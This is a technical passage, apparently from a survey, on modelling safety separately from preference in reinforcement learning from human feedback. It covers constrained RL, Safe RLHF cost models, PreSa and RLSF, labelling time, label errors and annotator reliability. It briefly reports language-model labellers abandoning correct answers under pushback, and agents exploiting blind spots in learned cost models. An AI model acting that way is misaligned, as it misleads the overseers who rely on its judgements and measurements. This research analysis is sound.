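Under the new instruction, the agent prefers the collision, although nobody has said that collisions matter less. Training on preferences for the new task could correct this, but the main attraction of transferring reasons is that the agent doesn't need those preferences.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens with written answers. In the safety category of RM-Bench, their model scored 96.9 when they gave it a suitable principle, but 92.2 when they asked about accuracy of information instead. The Bradley–Terry model scored 91.4. Their model had learned to recognise safer answers, but most of its advantage over the Bradley–Terry model depended on being given a suitable principle.

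A designer could combine the two approaches by using the graded label μ in ReCouPLe's reason loss. A safety reason, unlike a default reason, could then widen the gap along its direction without limit. The program would need to detect which sentences concern safety, but that is easier than identifying every hazard in advance. The agent would still add safety and everything else into a single total, so enough speed could outweigh a collision on a new task. Safe RLHF, a method for language models, avoids that sum by training a separate cost model for harm.

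## Modelling safety separately from preference

A separate cost model measures only how unsafe a step, a clip or an answer is. The agent then collects as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a limit.

### A penalty and a limit

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each new patch of track and loses a fixed penalty for each step on the grass. It can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Patches | Steps on grass | Total, penalty of 5 | Total, penalty of 20 | Allowed if the limit is 0 |
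|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Short cut | 24 | 1 | 19 | 4 | No |
| Long cut | 45 | 1 | 40 | 25 | No |

With a penalty of 5, the short cut is not worth taking but the long cut is. Raising the penalty to 20 does not change this, because the long cut gains 25 patches. A large enough gain in speed outweighs any fixed penalty for stepping on the grass, whereas a limit of zero steps on the grass rules out both cuts, however much they gain.

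A penalty above 25 would have the same effect on this track. But to choose it, the designer has to know the largest gain any plan could offer, and that gain may be higher on another track. To set a limit, the designer only has to decide how much time on the grass is acceptable.

### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit b to the usual states, actions and rewards. Let J_R(π) be the total reward that the policy π collects on average, and J_C(π) its average total cost. The problem is to

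maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Each hazard can have its own cost and limit, so a designer could allow a few steps on the grass but no collisions.

Most methods solve this with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty and lets training adjust its size:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops under zero.

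If the car is allowed an average of 0.1 steps on the grass per run, it can take the long cut in some runs and stay on the road in the others. When it takes the cut in a share q of its runs, it covers an average of 20 + 25q patches and spends an average of q steps on the grass. The best it can do within the limit is q = 0.1, which gives 22.5 patches. When λ is below 25, the car gains by taking the cut every time, so its time on the grass exceeds the limit and λ rises. When λ is above 25, the car never takes the cut and λ falls. The multiplier therefore hovers around 25, which a designer would otherwise have had to guess. If the cut gained 60 patches, λ would hover around 60.

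The car in this example still drives onto the grass in one run out of ten, because the limit applies to the average. Training may also swing between a policy that always takes the cut and one that never does, so only the average over many training steps meets the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that people deploy the model from the last step. It adds "optimistic" steps to the updates of both the policy and the multiplier to make training more stable.

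### Two records from one comparison

"Worse because unsafe" combines a judgement about the task with a judgement about safety. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, store the two separately. For each pair, one record states which clip is better for the task, and the other states whether each clip is safe. With weights of 1 and 0.75 for the graded label, the two ways of recording an answer compare as follows:

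| First clip | Second clip | Graded label | Better for the task | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on the road | Fast, on the grass | 1 | Second | Safe, unsafe |
| Slow, on the grass | Fast, on the grass | 0.5 | Second | Unsafe, unsafe |
| Fast, on the road | Slow, on the road | 0.75 | First | Safe, safe |
| Fast, on the road | Fast, on the road | 0.5 | Equal | Safe, safe |

Two unsafe clips get the same graded label as two equally good safe clips, but the separate records distinguish the two pairs. They also show that the faster of the two unsafe cars made more progress.

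However, a program cannot always recover both records from a single justified preference. In the first row, the person prefers the slow car because the fast one is on the grass. That answer supplies the safety label, but the person hasn't said which car did better at the task. If the program copies the overall preference into the reward model, the model learns to score fast driving lower. To avoid this, the program has to ask a second question or leave the task record blank. Kazantzidis and colleagues' clip-by-clip format leaves it blank whenever either clip is unsafe, as in about three quarters of their racing pairs.

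Gong and colleagues tested whether such task preferences matter. From the training data for eight simulated robot tasks, they removed every pair in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe. They scale reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data, and cost so that 1 is the limit. Removing the pairs reduced the average reward from 0.41 to 0.05 and raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.77. Training on only 100 unfiltered pairs gave a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.01, so a smaller dataset does not explain the lower reward but could explain the higher cost. An agent can evidently still learn a good deal about the task from unsafe clips.

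### A cost model with a boundary at zero

A cost model can learn from comparisons and safety labels together. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this for answers written by a language model. Let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of two answers, the first of which people judged more harmful. Let s be 1 for an answer they labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The loss is

L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

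The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between harmful and harmless, with a cost of 0.

If both answers are harmful, costs of 2 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.20 + 0.13 + 0.47 = 0.80. Subtracting 3 from both costs gives −1 and −2.5, which would classify both answers as harmless. The first term is still 0.20 because the difference between the costs has not changed, but the total loss rises to 4.09. The safety labels therefore set the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine.

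The comparisons also help. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less. A yes/no label does not show which of two harmful answers is worse, so a model that still gives harmful answers gets less guidance on how to improve.

### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

In Safe RLHF, people first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a prompt asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies in detail ranks higher for helpfulness, and the one that refuses ranks higher for harmlessness.

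For comparison, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for each pair of answers from their first round. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7 per cent of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. Training on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

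Human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, to be harmful on the researchers' own test prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share fell to 2.45 per cent, and people also rated the model as more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had made the model misbehave, so the improvement comes from these prompts as well as from the cost model.

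Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. This supports adjusting the weight during training, although a fixed weight between those tested might have done as well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

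It is less clear how often the two goals conflict. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of this kind, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a positive link. In its tests, a model trained only for helpfulness gave a more harmless answer than the starting model 60.7 per cent of the time. Safe RLHF raised this to 76.5 per cent, and the paper's own method, PbCRL, to 82.1 per cent. These two methods, which both use a cost, also scored higher for helpfulness than training without one, so making a model safer does not always make it less helpful.

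### From an average limit to a stricter one

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this. They instead limit the average cost by requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d is a margin that the designer chooses. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit when d = 0, despite the harmful answer, but not when d = 1.

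Several later methods set a stricter limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains each sample instead of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while it generates an answer.

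*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the procedure to models that also take images, again with separate annotations for helpfulness and safety. *BSO* (2026) criticises Safe RLHF as complex and requiring a lot of computation, and describes a simpler method called SafeDPO. SafeDPO reverses any pair in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then trains the language model directly on the resulting preferences. This avoids a cost model and reinforcement learning, but it recombines the helpfulness and safety judgements into one record, which cannot show that both answers were unsafe.

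### Finding the unsafe steps in a labelled run

A language model's answer can be given a single cost, but an agent driving a car has to learn which of its steps were unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), in which the reward is known in advance and the agent has to learn only the cost. The program divides each run into segments, and a segment can be a single step or the entire run. An evaluator watches the whole run and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

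Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of these values. For a long segment, this product is close to zero. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues trained on the product directly, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

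They therefore give each step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. If a step occurs G times in safe segments and B times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

p = G / (G + B)

A step gets a cost of 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70 of 100 runs on the island end in the water. A move into the water never occurs in a safe run, so its p is 0 and its cost is 1. A move far inland that occurs in 25 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones has a p of 0.71, so its cost is 0. But if every run begins with the same move, that move occurs in 30 safe runs and 70 unsafe ones. Its p is 0.3, so the program wrongly treats it as unsafe.

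If the labels are correct, the program may mark safe steps as unsafe but never the reverse, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee requires feedback on every combination of state and action, which is unrealistic in a large environment. The errors can also persist, because an agent that avoids a place after a false alarm never collects the safe runs that would correct it. Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the limit slightly to compensate, which improved the reward in one task, but raising it by more than the error breaks the guarantee.

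### Questions about novel runs

RLSF sends the evaluator only runs that contain enough new states. A state is new if it has not appeared in any run the evaluator has seen. To count states that never repeat exactly, RLSF multiplies each state's numbers by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Similar states usually get the same signs and so count as one. RLSF sends many runs at first and fewer as the agent's behaviour settles down.

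In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 questions and gave better results than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, with a budget of 2,000. Each result averages only three training runs. Like the familiarity rule in Frye and Feige's method, the novelty rule does not specifically target danger, so the agent may ask many questions about new but harmless places.

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained problems, and gave PPO-Lagrangian the true cost. The table shows some of the results. Violations are the share of steps that break a zero limit. In the goal and push tasks, the agent may instead incur a total cost of up to 40 or 35.

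| Task | Return, true cost | Violations or cost | Return, RLSF | Violations or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |

By the researchers' count, RLSF achieved about 80 per cent of the other method's return in 7 of 11 tasks, but only about half in the two push tasks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RLSF, since its figures are averages over six training runs and the other method's come from the best single run.

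These results provide little evidence about learning from people, because a program with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. One label per run was enough for the velocity tasks and most of the position tasks, which used between about 650 and 4,200 labels. This approach failed with small obstacles, because an agent touches them only briefly in a run of 1,000 steps, so the program labelled every step in the goal and push tasks. Point Goal took about 7,900 runs, or 7.9 million labels, which would take a person three months at one label per second without a break.

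One clear advantage of the learned cost over a preference for a particular run is that another agent can use it. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple robot called Point, leaving out measurements of the robot's own movement, and then used it to train a different robot, Doggo, from scratch. On the goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained on the true cost.

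RLSF transfers less well to language models. In the tests of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a model trained with RLSF beat the starting model on harmlessness only 54.2 per cent of the time, less often than a model trained for helpfulness alone. The paper notes that RLSF was designed for continuous control.

### Training the policy without a cost model

Errors in a learned reward and a learned cost can add up over a long run. Gong and colleagues therefore train the policy directly on recorded clips with a method called PreSa, short for Preference and Safety Alignment. The policy first learns to imitate all the recordings. A copy of it, π_ref, then serves as a reference, and each clip gets the score

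ψ = β Σₜ γᵗ log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

where β is a scaling constant. The score is high if the new policy is more likely than the reference to choose the actions in the clip. Let z be the average score of all clips, and let y be 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. The policy counts as classifying the clip correctly with probability σ(y(ψ − z)). Training minimises the preference loss, subject to an average of at least δ for this probability.

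With δ = 0.95, a typical safe clip has to score about 2.9 above the average and a typical unsafe one about 2.9 below it. When a person prefers an unsafe clip for its speed, the preference loss makes the clip's actions more likely, while the constraint makes them less likely. A Lagrange multiplier again sets the balance between the loss and the constraint.

In a task with a flying drone, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. But a designer cannot use δ to set an acceptable level of risk, such as at most one collision in 1,000 runs. A value of 0.95 means that the policy separates the recorded safe clips from the unsafe ones well, not that 95 per cent of its own runs will be safe.

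The researchers tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, using labels from a program, and compared it with a version of Safe RLHF adapted to recorded clips. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Group of tasks | PreSa, reward | PreSa, cost | Safe RLHF, reward | Safe RLHF, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletGym (8 tasks) | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.25 |
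| SafetyGym (21 tasks) | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.70 |

PreSa was safer in all three groups but earned less reward. Its average cost on SafetyGym exceeded the limit, partly because it incurred four to six times the permitted cost in two tasks with a speed limit. The main paper's average of 0.78 covers only ten selected SafetyGym tasks.

A smaller experiment with real people tests the idea of separate records more directly. People labelled clips of a simulated car at an intersection and in a U-turn. In separate passes, they gave task preferences, safety labels and an overall preference that took both into account. Human evaluators then judged other runs without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85 per cent of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77 per cent for a policy trained on the overall preferences and 63 per cent for the adapted Safe RLHF. PreSa also did best on the task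 itself.

This result is encouraging, but if each method had 30 runs per task, PreSa's advantage over the policy trained on overall preferences is about five runs out of 60, or 1.2 standard errors. PreSa also learned from three answers per pair (one preference and two safety labels), while the other policy learned from one. The experiment therefore does not show whether asking separate questions works better than collecting the same number of answers about overall preference.

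### Learning a constraint from fewer answers

Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that constraints often match what people want better than a reward that adds objectives together. A passenger wants to arrive as quickly as possible while the car drives safely, and does not want it to trade safety for speed. Lindner also cites a review that found loopholes and unsafe incentives in many published reward functions for driving.

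One of his methods learns constraints from safe demonstrations, even if the demonstrators had different, unknown goals. It builds a convex set from the average features of the demonstrations. Suppose one driver's average speed and average closeness to other cars are 0.2 and 0.6 on some scale, and another's are 0.6 and 0.2. If each safety limit applies to a weighted sum of these features, a policy with averages of 0.4 and 0.4 must also be safe, because it lies halfway between two safe ones. The agent can then pursue a new goal using any policy whose averages fall inside the set, without knowing the limits. It may be too cautious, since a policy outside the set could also be safe, and the argument fails if the features leave out something that matters, such as ice.

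Lindner's other method asks people whether particular runs are safe. It searches for the best option that satisfies an unknown linear constraint, so the agent does not have to learn the whole boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, once the agent knows that one route is safe, it only needs to ask about faster routes, since those could improve its choice. Under RLSF's novelty rule, the agent would also ask about a slower route simply because it was new.

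### Adding an unsafe region in words

People can also describe a danger that nobody anticipated when the robot was trained. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) proposes using such descriptions while the robot is operating. A vision-language model, which relates text to camera images, converts the feedback and the robot's observations into a new constraint. A control method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can then account for that constraint.

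Reachability analysis starts with the states that count as failures and identifies the other states from which the robot can no longer avoid them. Suppose a person warns a robot about a wet patch of floor. If the robot is moving towards the patch at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. At that speed, a position 1.5 metres from the patch is unsafe if the robot cannot steer around it, even though the floor there is dry. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs only 0.5 metres to stop, so the same position is safe.

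This approach suits free-text warnings because the person does not need to rank anything and the designer does not need to list every hazard beforehand. The robot's physics, rather than the wording of the task, then determines how early it has to react. But the calculation only keeps the robot out of the region that the vision-language model has marked. If the model marks a dry patch of floor by mistake, the robot will avoid that patch and may still drive through the wet one.

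### What the limit depends on

A designer can choose a limit sensibly only if the cost has a clear meaning. In RLSF, a limit of 40 allows up to 40 steps that incur a cost in each run. In Safe RLHF, the cost has a meaningful zero point but no natural unit, so the designer has to find a suitable margin d by trial and error. Sometimes no policy can meet the limit, as at the tip of the spit. A cost model can reveal this, but the designer still has to program the agent to stop and call for help, because an ordinary Lagrangian method would only keep raising λ.

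The cost model also needs enough examples of both safe and unsafe clips. If one clip in a hundred is unsafe, 500 comparisons contain about ten unsafe clips and possibly none with a particular hazard. The driver in DROPJ's simulator avoided this shortage by leaving the road on purpose. Gong and colleagues had too few safe clips in one task, where only about 4,000 of 20,000 met the strictest limit. They weight the two classes differently to correct for such imbalances. Without these weights, the average cost on four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72.

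Even a well-chosen limit applies only to the learned cost. If a cost model misses one unsafe step in five at random, an agent with a measured cost of 10 has a true cost of 12.5. In practice the result can be much worse, because the misses are not random and training favours plans that earn high reward at low measured cost. If the model fails to recognise potholes in the shade, a car can drive through all of them without using up any of its limit. Causal confusion can also affect cost models, as it can reward models.

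In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about one in seven test answers as safe or unsafe. Researchers still use the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to measure harm when training a small language model, so the same errors can carry over to new models even when those models meet their limit on measured harm exactly.

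## What reasons cost people and what happens when they are wrong

A reward model or cost model reproduces the mistakes in the answers it is trained on. Asking people for reasons could lead to more mistakes or make answering take longer. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured answer times in their Car Racing study, changed some answers on purpose, and had a second person label the same pairs of clips.

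### How long an answer takes

These are the average seconds per question. The numbers in brackets appear to be standard deviations. The last two rows come from the obstacle version of the game.

| Question | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 7.09 (6.47) | 6.39 (5.49) |
| Preference, "equal" allowed | 7.36 (5.45) | 7.48 (7.24) |
| With a safety justification | 7.88 (5.83) | 8.09 (5.15) |
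| With grass and potholes | 8.66 (7.58) | – |
| With grass, potholes and cars | 9.07 (7.85) | – |

For the first labeller, giving a safety justification added 0.5 seconds to a preference when "equal" was allowed and 0.8 seconds when it wasn't. Over 500 pairs, that makes 66 minutes with justifications, compared with 62 minutes for preferences with "equal" allowed and 59 minutes without it. The answer times vary by much more than these differences. If each average covers 500 independent answers, 0.5 seconds is about 1.5 standard errors, so the true extra time could be anything from zero to just over a second. Both labellers also knew the questions well, and newcomers might need longer. The times per question are similar to the 5.9 to 8.3 seconds in the trial with the small robot.

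The question format probably keeps the extra time low, because the program doesn't ask for a preference when at least one clip is unsafe, as was the case in about three quarters of the answered pairs. If most clips were safe, people would usually have to answer all three questions. In their conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude from the times that justifications also take little extra mental effort, but they did not measure it.

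The number of comparisons affects the total time far more than the reasons do. At 9.07 seconds each, the 1,500 pairs for the game with potholes and cars take about 3 hours 47 minutes. That is 161 minutes more than for the original game, and 131 of those minutes come from the additional pairs.

Skipped pairs add to the time needed for each usable answer. Each labeller answered between 390 and 428 of the 600 pairs. If the average of 7.88 seconds includes the skipped pairs, a usable justified preference took 11 to 12 seconds. Without the "equal" button, people also had to skip every pair they would have called equal, so plain preferences take more time than the figure of 7.09 seconds suggests. A label for a single step took 1.66 seconds, but the best model trained on such labels needed 2,205 of them, which took 61 minutes. A designer could save time by asking for reasons on only some pairs,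 since ReCouPLe worked almost as well with reasons for a quarter of them.

### Wrong answers about safe and unsafe clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by randomly changing some of the answers used to train their best models. They first changed 60 per cent of the answers to non-critical queries, in which both cars stay on the road. Both plain-preference models became much worse. The justified model lost less of its score, and its car still spent almost no time on the grass. When they changed answers to critical queries instead, all three models failed, though the justified model held up somewhat with up to 10 per cent of errors before breaking down after 15 per cent.

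The two percentages represent similar numbers of answers. If the 500 training pairs had the same mix as the 600 that both people labelled, about 86 were non-critical and 271 critical. The justified model therefore tolerated about 50 wrong answers about safe clips but not about 40 wrong answers about unsafe ones.

Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute this to the range of the graded label μ. With weights of 1 for safety and 0.75 for the default justification, an answer about two safe clips can only move μ between 0.25 and 0.75. A wrong answer there is off by at most 0.5, while a wrong plain preference can be off by 1.

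But the narrower range weakens correct answers as much as wrong ones. Suppose the person prefers the first clip, and the program replaces 60 per cent of such answers with one of the other two at random. The average plain label falls from 1 to 0.55, and the average justified label from 0.75 to 0.525. Both still favour the first clip slightly, with best-fitting reward gaps of 0.20 and 0.10. In the justified model, confused answers about speed count half as much relative to the untouched answers about safety. The car therefore stays on the road, which probably also preserves much of its score, but the model is no better protected against learning the wrong lesson about speed.

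Errors in critical queries use the full range from 0 to 1 under every method. They also put a limit on the reward gap, which a safety weight of 1 otherwise leaves unbounded:

| Share of safety labels reversed | Average label | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | unbounded |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Reversing a tenth of the labels has the same average effect as lowering the safety weight to 0.9. With that weight, the car spent 11.7 per cent of its steps on the grass. When 25 per cent of the labels are reversed, a safety justification separates two clips no further than a default justification does.

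A complete reversal is a severe mistake, though, and the clip-by-clip questions make it unlikely. Suppose the car in the first clip stays on the road and the car in the second touches the grass:

| What the person does | μ |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 1 |
| Misses the grass but still prefers the first clip | 0.75 |
| Calls both clips unsafe | 0.5 |
| Misses the grass and prefers the second clip for its speed | 0.25 |
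| Calls the first unsafe and the second safe | 0 |

A person produces a label of 0 only by getting both safety questions wrong, for example by mixing up the clips. Real oversights may therefore do less damage than the test suggests if most of the test's changed answers were reversals.

People are more likely to make mistakes on close calls, and these mistakes can do more harm than mistakes on clear-cut pairs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed preference labels used to train reward models for language. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest difference left it mostly intact. This may be because mistakes on clear-cut pairs contradict many other answers. Such damage is also hard to notice, because the models' accuracy on unseen pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage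 points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed at random.

### Two labellers and the pairs they skipped

The second labeller in the Car Racing study judged the same 600 pairs with justifications:

| Pairs | Same answer | Different answers | Answered by only one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 287 | 6 | 32 | 325 |
| Non-critical | 75 | 22 | 6 | 103 |
| Skipped by both | – | – | – | 172 |

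Excluding skipped pairs, Kazantzidis and colleagues report disagreement on 6 of 293 critical queries (about 2 per cent) and 22 of 97 other queries (about 23 per cent). This pattern is favourable because the method can tolerate confusion about speed but not about safety.

Both disagreement rates would probably be higher if the labellers had to answer every pair. They skipped pairs because the simulator had produced nonsense or because the right answer was debatable, and people are most likely to disagree on such pairs. If a pair that only one labeller answered counts as a disagreement, the rates rise to 12 per cent for critical queries and 27 per cent for the others. The two labellers gave the same answer to 362 of the 600 pairs (60 per cent).

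Skipping is still sensible, because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. But a figure of 2 per cent does not mean that two people would agree about 98 per cent of what a car does. The agent has learned least about the debatable situations, because people skip them, but it still has to handle them when it drives.

The model trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass and scored about as well as the first, at 2,086, but its car drove close to the edge slightly more often. The researchers think this is because the second labeller treated most borderline clips as safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. This difference hardly appears in the agreement rate, but it can still change how the agent drives.

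### Flagging answers that look wrong

Kazantzidis and colleagues also propose an automatic check for mistakes. It uses an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on answers known to be correct:

1. For each new pair, every model predicts the probability that the person prefers the first clip.
2. The program calculates the average prediction and how far the models differ from one another.
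3. It accepts the person's answer if μ is close enough to the average and the models are close enough to each other.
4. Otherwise it asks the person to check the answer.

Suppose three models predict 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, and both thresholds are 0.05. The program accepts a label of 1, which is 0.03 from the average, and queries a label of 0. If the models predict 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it queries any answer.

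The researchers tested error detection only after the main experiment, by corrupting some answers and checking whether the program found them. With thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, the program detected debatable answers without constant interruptions. Much looser thresholds were enough to catch obvious oversights.

Tight thresholds can also flag correct answers, because default labels can conflict. In the example of a fast, a medium and a slow clip, each pair is labelled 0.75, but the best-fitting model predicts 0.68 for the two neighbouring pairs and 0.82 for the fast and slow clips. All three predictions are 0.07 from the label, so with a threshold of 0.05 the program would query three correct answers.

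A more basic limit is that the ensemble measures consistency with earlier answers, so someone who always calls the kerb safe would pass every time. The first person to report ice would probably be asked to check their answer, because no earlier answer covers ice. Checking takes a few seconds if they stand by the warning, but if they give in, the dataset loses a valuable label.

Language models used as labellers might often change their answers when challenged. Wu had thirteen models choose between two answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4 per cent of cases. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. Whether the labeller is a person or a model, a designer could replay both clips and repeat the question without revealing which answer the ensemble expects.

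### Whether people know their own reasons

Besides making mistakes about the clips, people may be wrong about why they preferred one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that they explain a choice by naming whatever cause seems plausible. Wu describes one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences they believed they saw.

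Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and also a plausible cause. A car driving onto the grass meets both conditions, but a habit of favouring the clip on the right does not, so a labeller with that habit would probably never report it. A program could detect the habit by showing some pairs twice with the sides exchanged.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that their data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to give the answers they think an experimenter wants. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are "a rich source of data" to combine with other data.

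Later experiments tested individual choices more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 13 per cent of 354 such trials and, counting all forms of detection, in no more than 26 per cent. They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a similar result for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the switches.

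Wu applied the idea to people who label preferences for language models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of written answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for a justification. They noticed in only 9 per cent of 200 trials. Their justifications fell into four groups:

| Justification | Trials |
|---|---|
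| Objects that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Refers to the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Refers to the exchanged answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

People clearly invented a reason for an answer they hadn't chosen in about a fifth of the trials. In a larger share, the reason still matched their original choice, so some of them may have remembered that choice without paying attention to the new text. Wu also cites a 2025 pupil-size study that suggests some people notice a swap without reporting it. Both shares are approximate because language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks.

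These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, but not that their explanations of real choices are usually false. The conditions also made accurate explanations harder to give. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, little better than chance, so many may have had no strong preference to explain. They also saw only one answer while writing their reason. In Car Racing, the person can replay both clips and answers the safety questions before giving a preference, so the reason cannot be an excuse for a choice already made.

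### Claims about the clip and claims about oneself

A safety label can be correct even if it isn't the real reason for the labeller's preference. For example, a labeller might choose the left clip out of habit and then correctly mark the right one as unsafe because its car left the road.

DROPJ, the Car Racing method, needs only the person's claim about the clip. Once the person has called one clip safe and the other unsafe, the program sets μ without any information about their motives. The warnings in the island experiments and the safety labels in Safe RLHF work the same way. For these methods, whether people watch carefully matters more than Nisbett and Wilson's argument.

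Methods that ask people which feature decided their preference depend more on people knowing why they chose. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to their choice. Peng and colleagues treat every feature a person leaves out as irrelevant. If smooth steering influenced the choice but the person mentioned only speed, their program would teach the reward model to ignore steering.

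The real cause of a person's choice is not always what a designer wants the agent to learn. If people favour whichever clip is on the right but explain their choices by the distance to obstacles, it is better for the reward model to learn about distance. The stated reason only has to be true of the clips. A program that can measure distances could flag an answer that says a car stayed farther from obstacles when it actually came closer.

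Claims about what is on the screen can also be wrong. One of Wu's participants chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the answers were swapped, they praised the other one as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Another person could find this mistake, unlike a false motive, by reading the text.

### Dangers the labeller cannot see

A labeller who cannot see a hazard may even prefer the dangerous clip. If the first car drives safely and the second crosses invisible ice at higher speed, a labeller who prefers the faster car gives a label of 0.25 instead of 1, and the agent learns to favour the icy road. A second labeller would not help, because they would see the same picture, and neither would the ensemble, because its models learned from people who saw similar ones.

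In a learned simulator, a hazard may also be missing from the picture or appear where none exists. Kazantzidis and colleagues call these artefacts hallucinations and let people skip the affected clips, but the two labellers sometimes disagreed about whether an artefact was serious enough to skip the clip. A dark patch that flickers in and out of view could be a pothole the simulator reproduces badly or an error in the image. If the simulator is worst at rare hazards, people will skip those clips most often, so the reward model will get the fewest labels for rare hazards, where labels are most needed.

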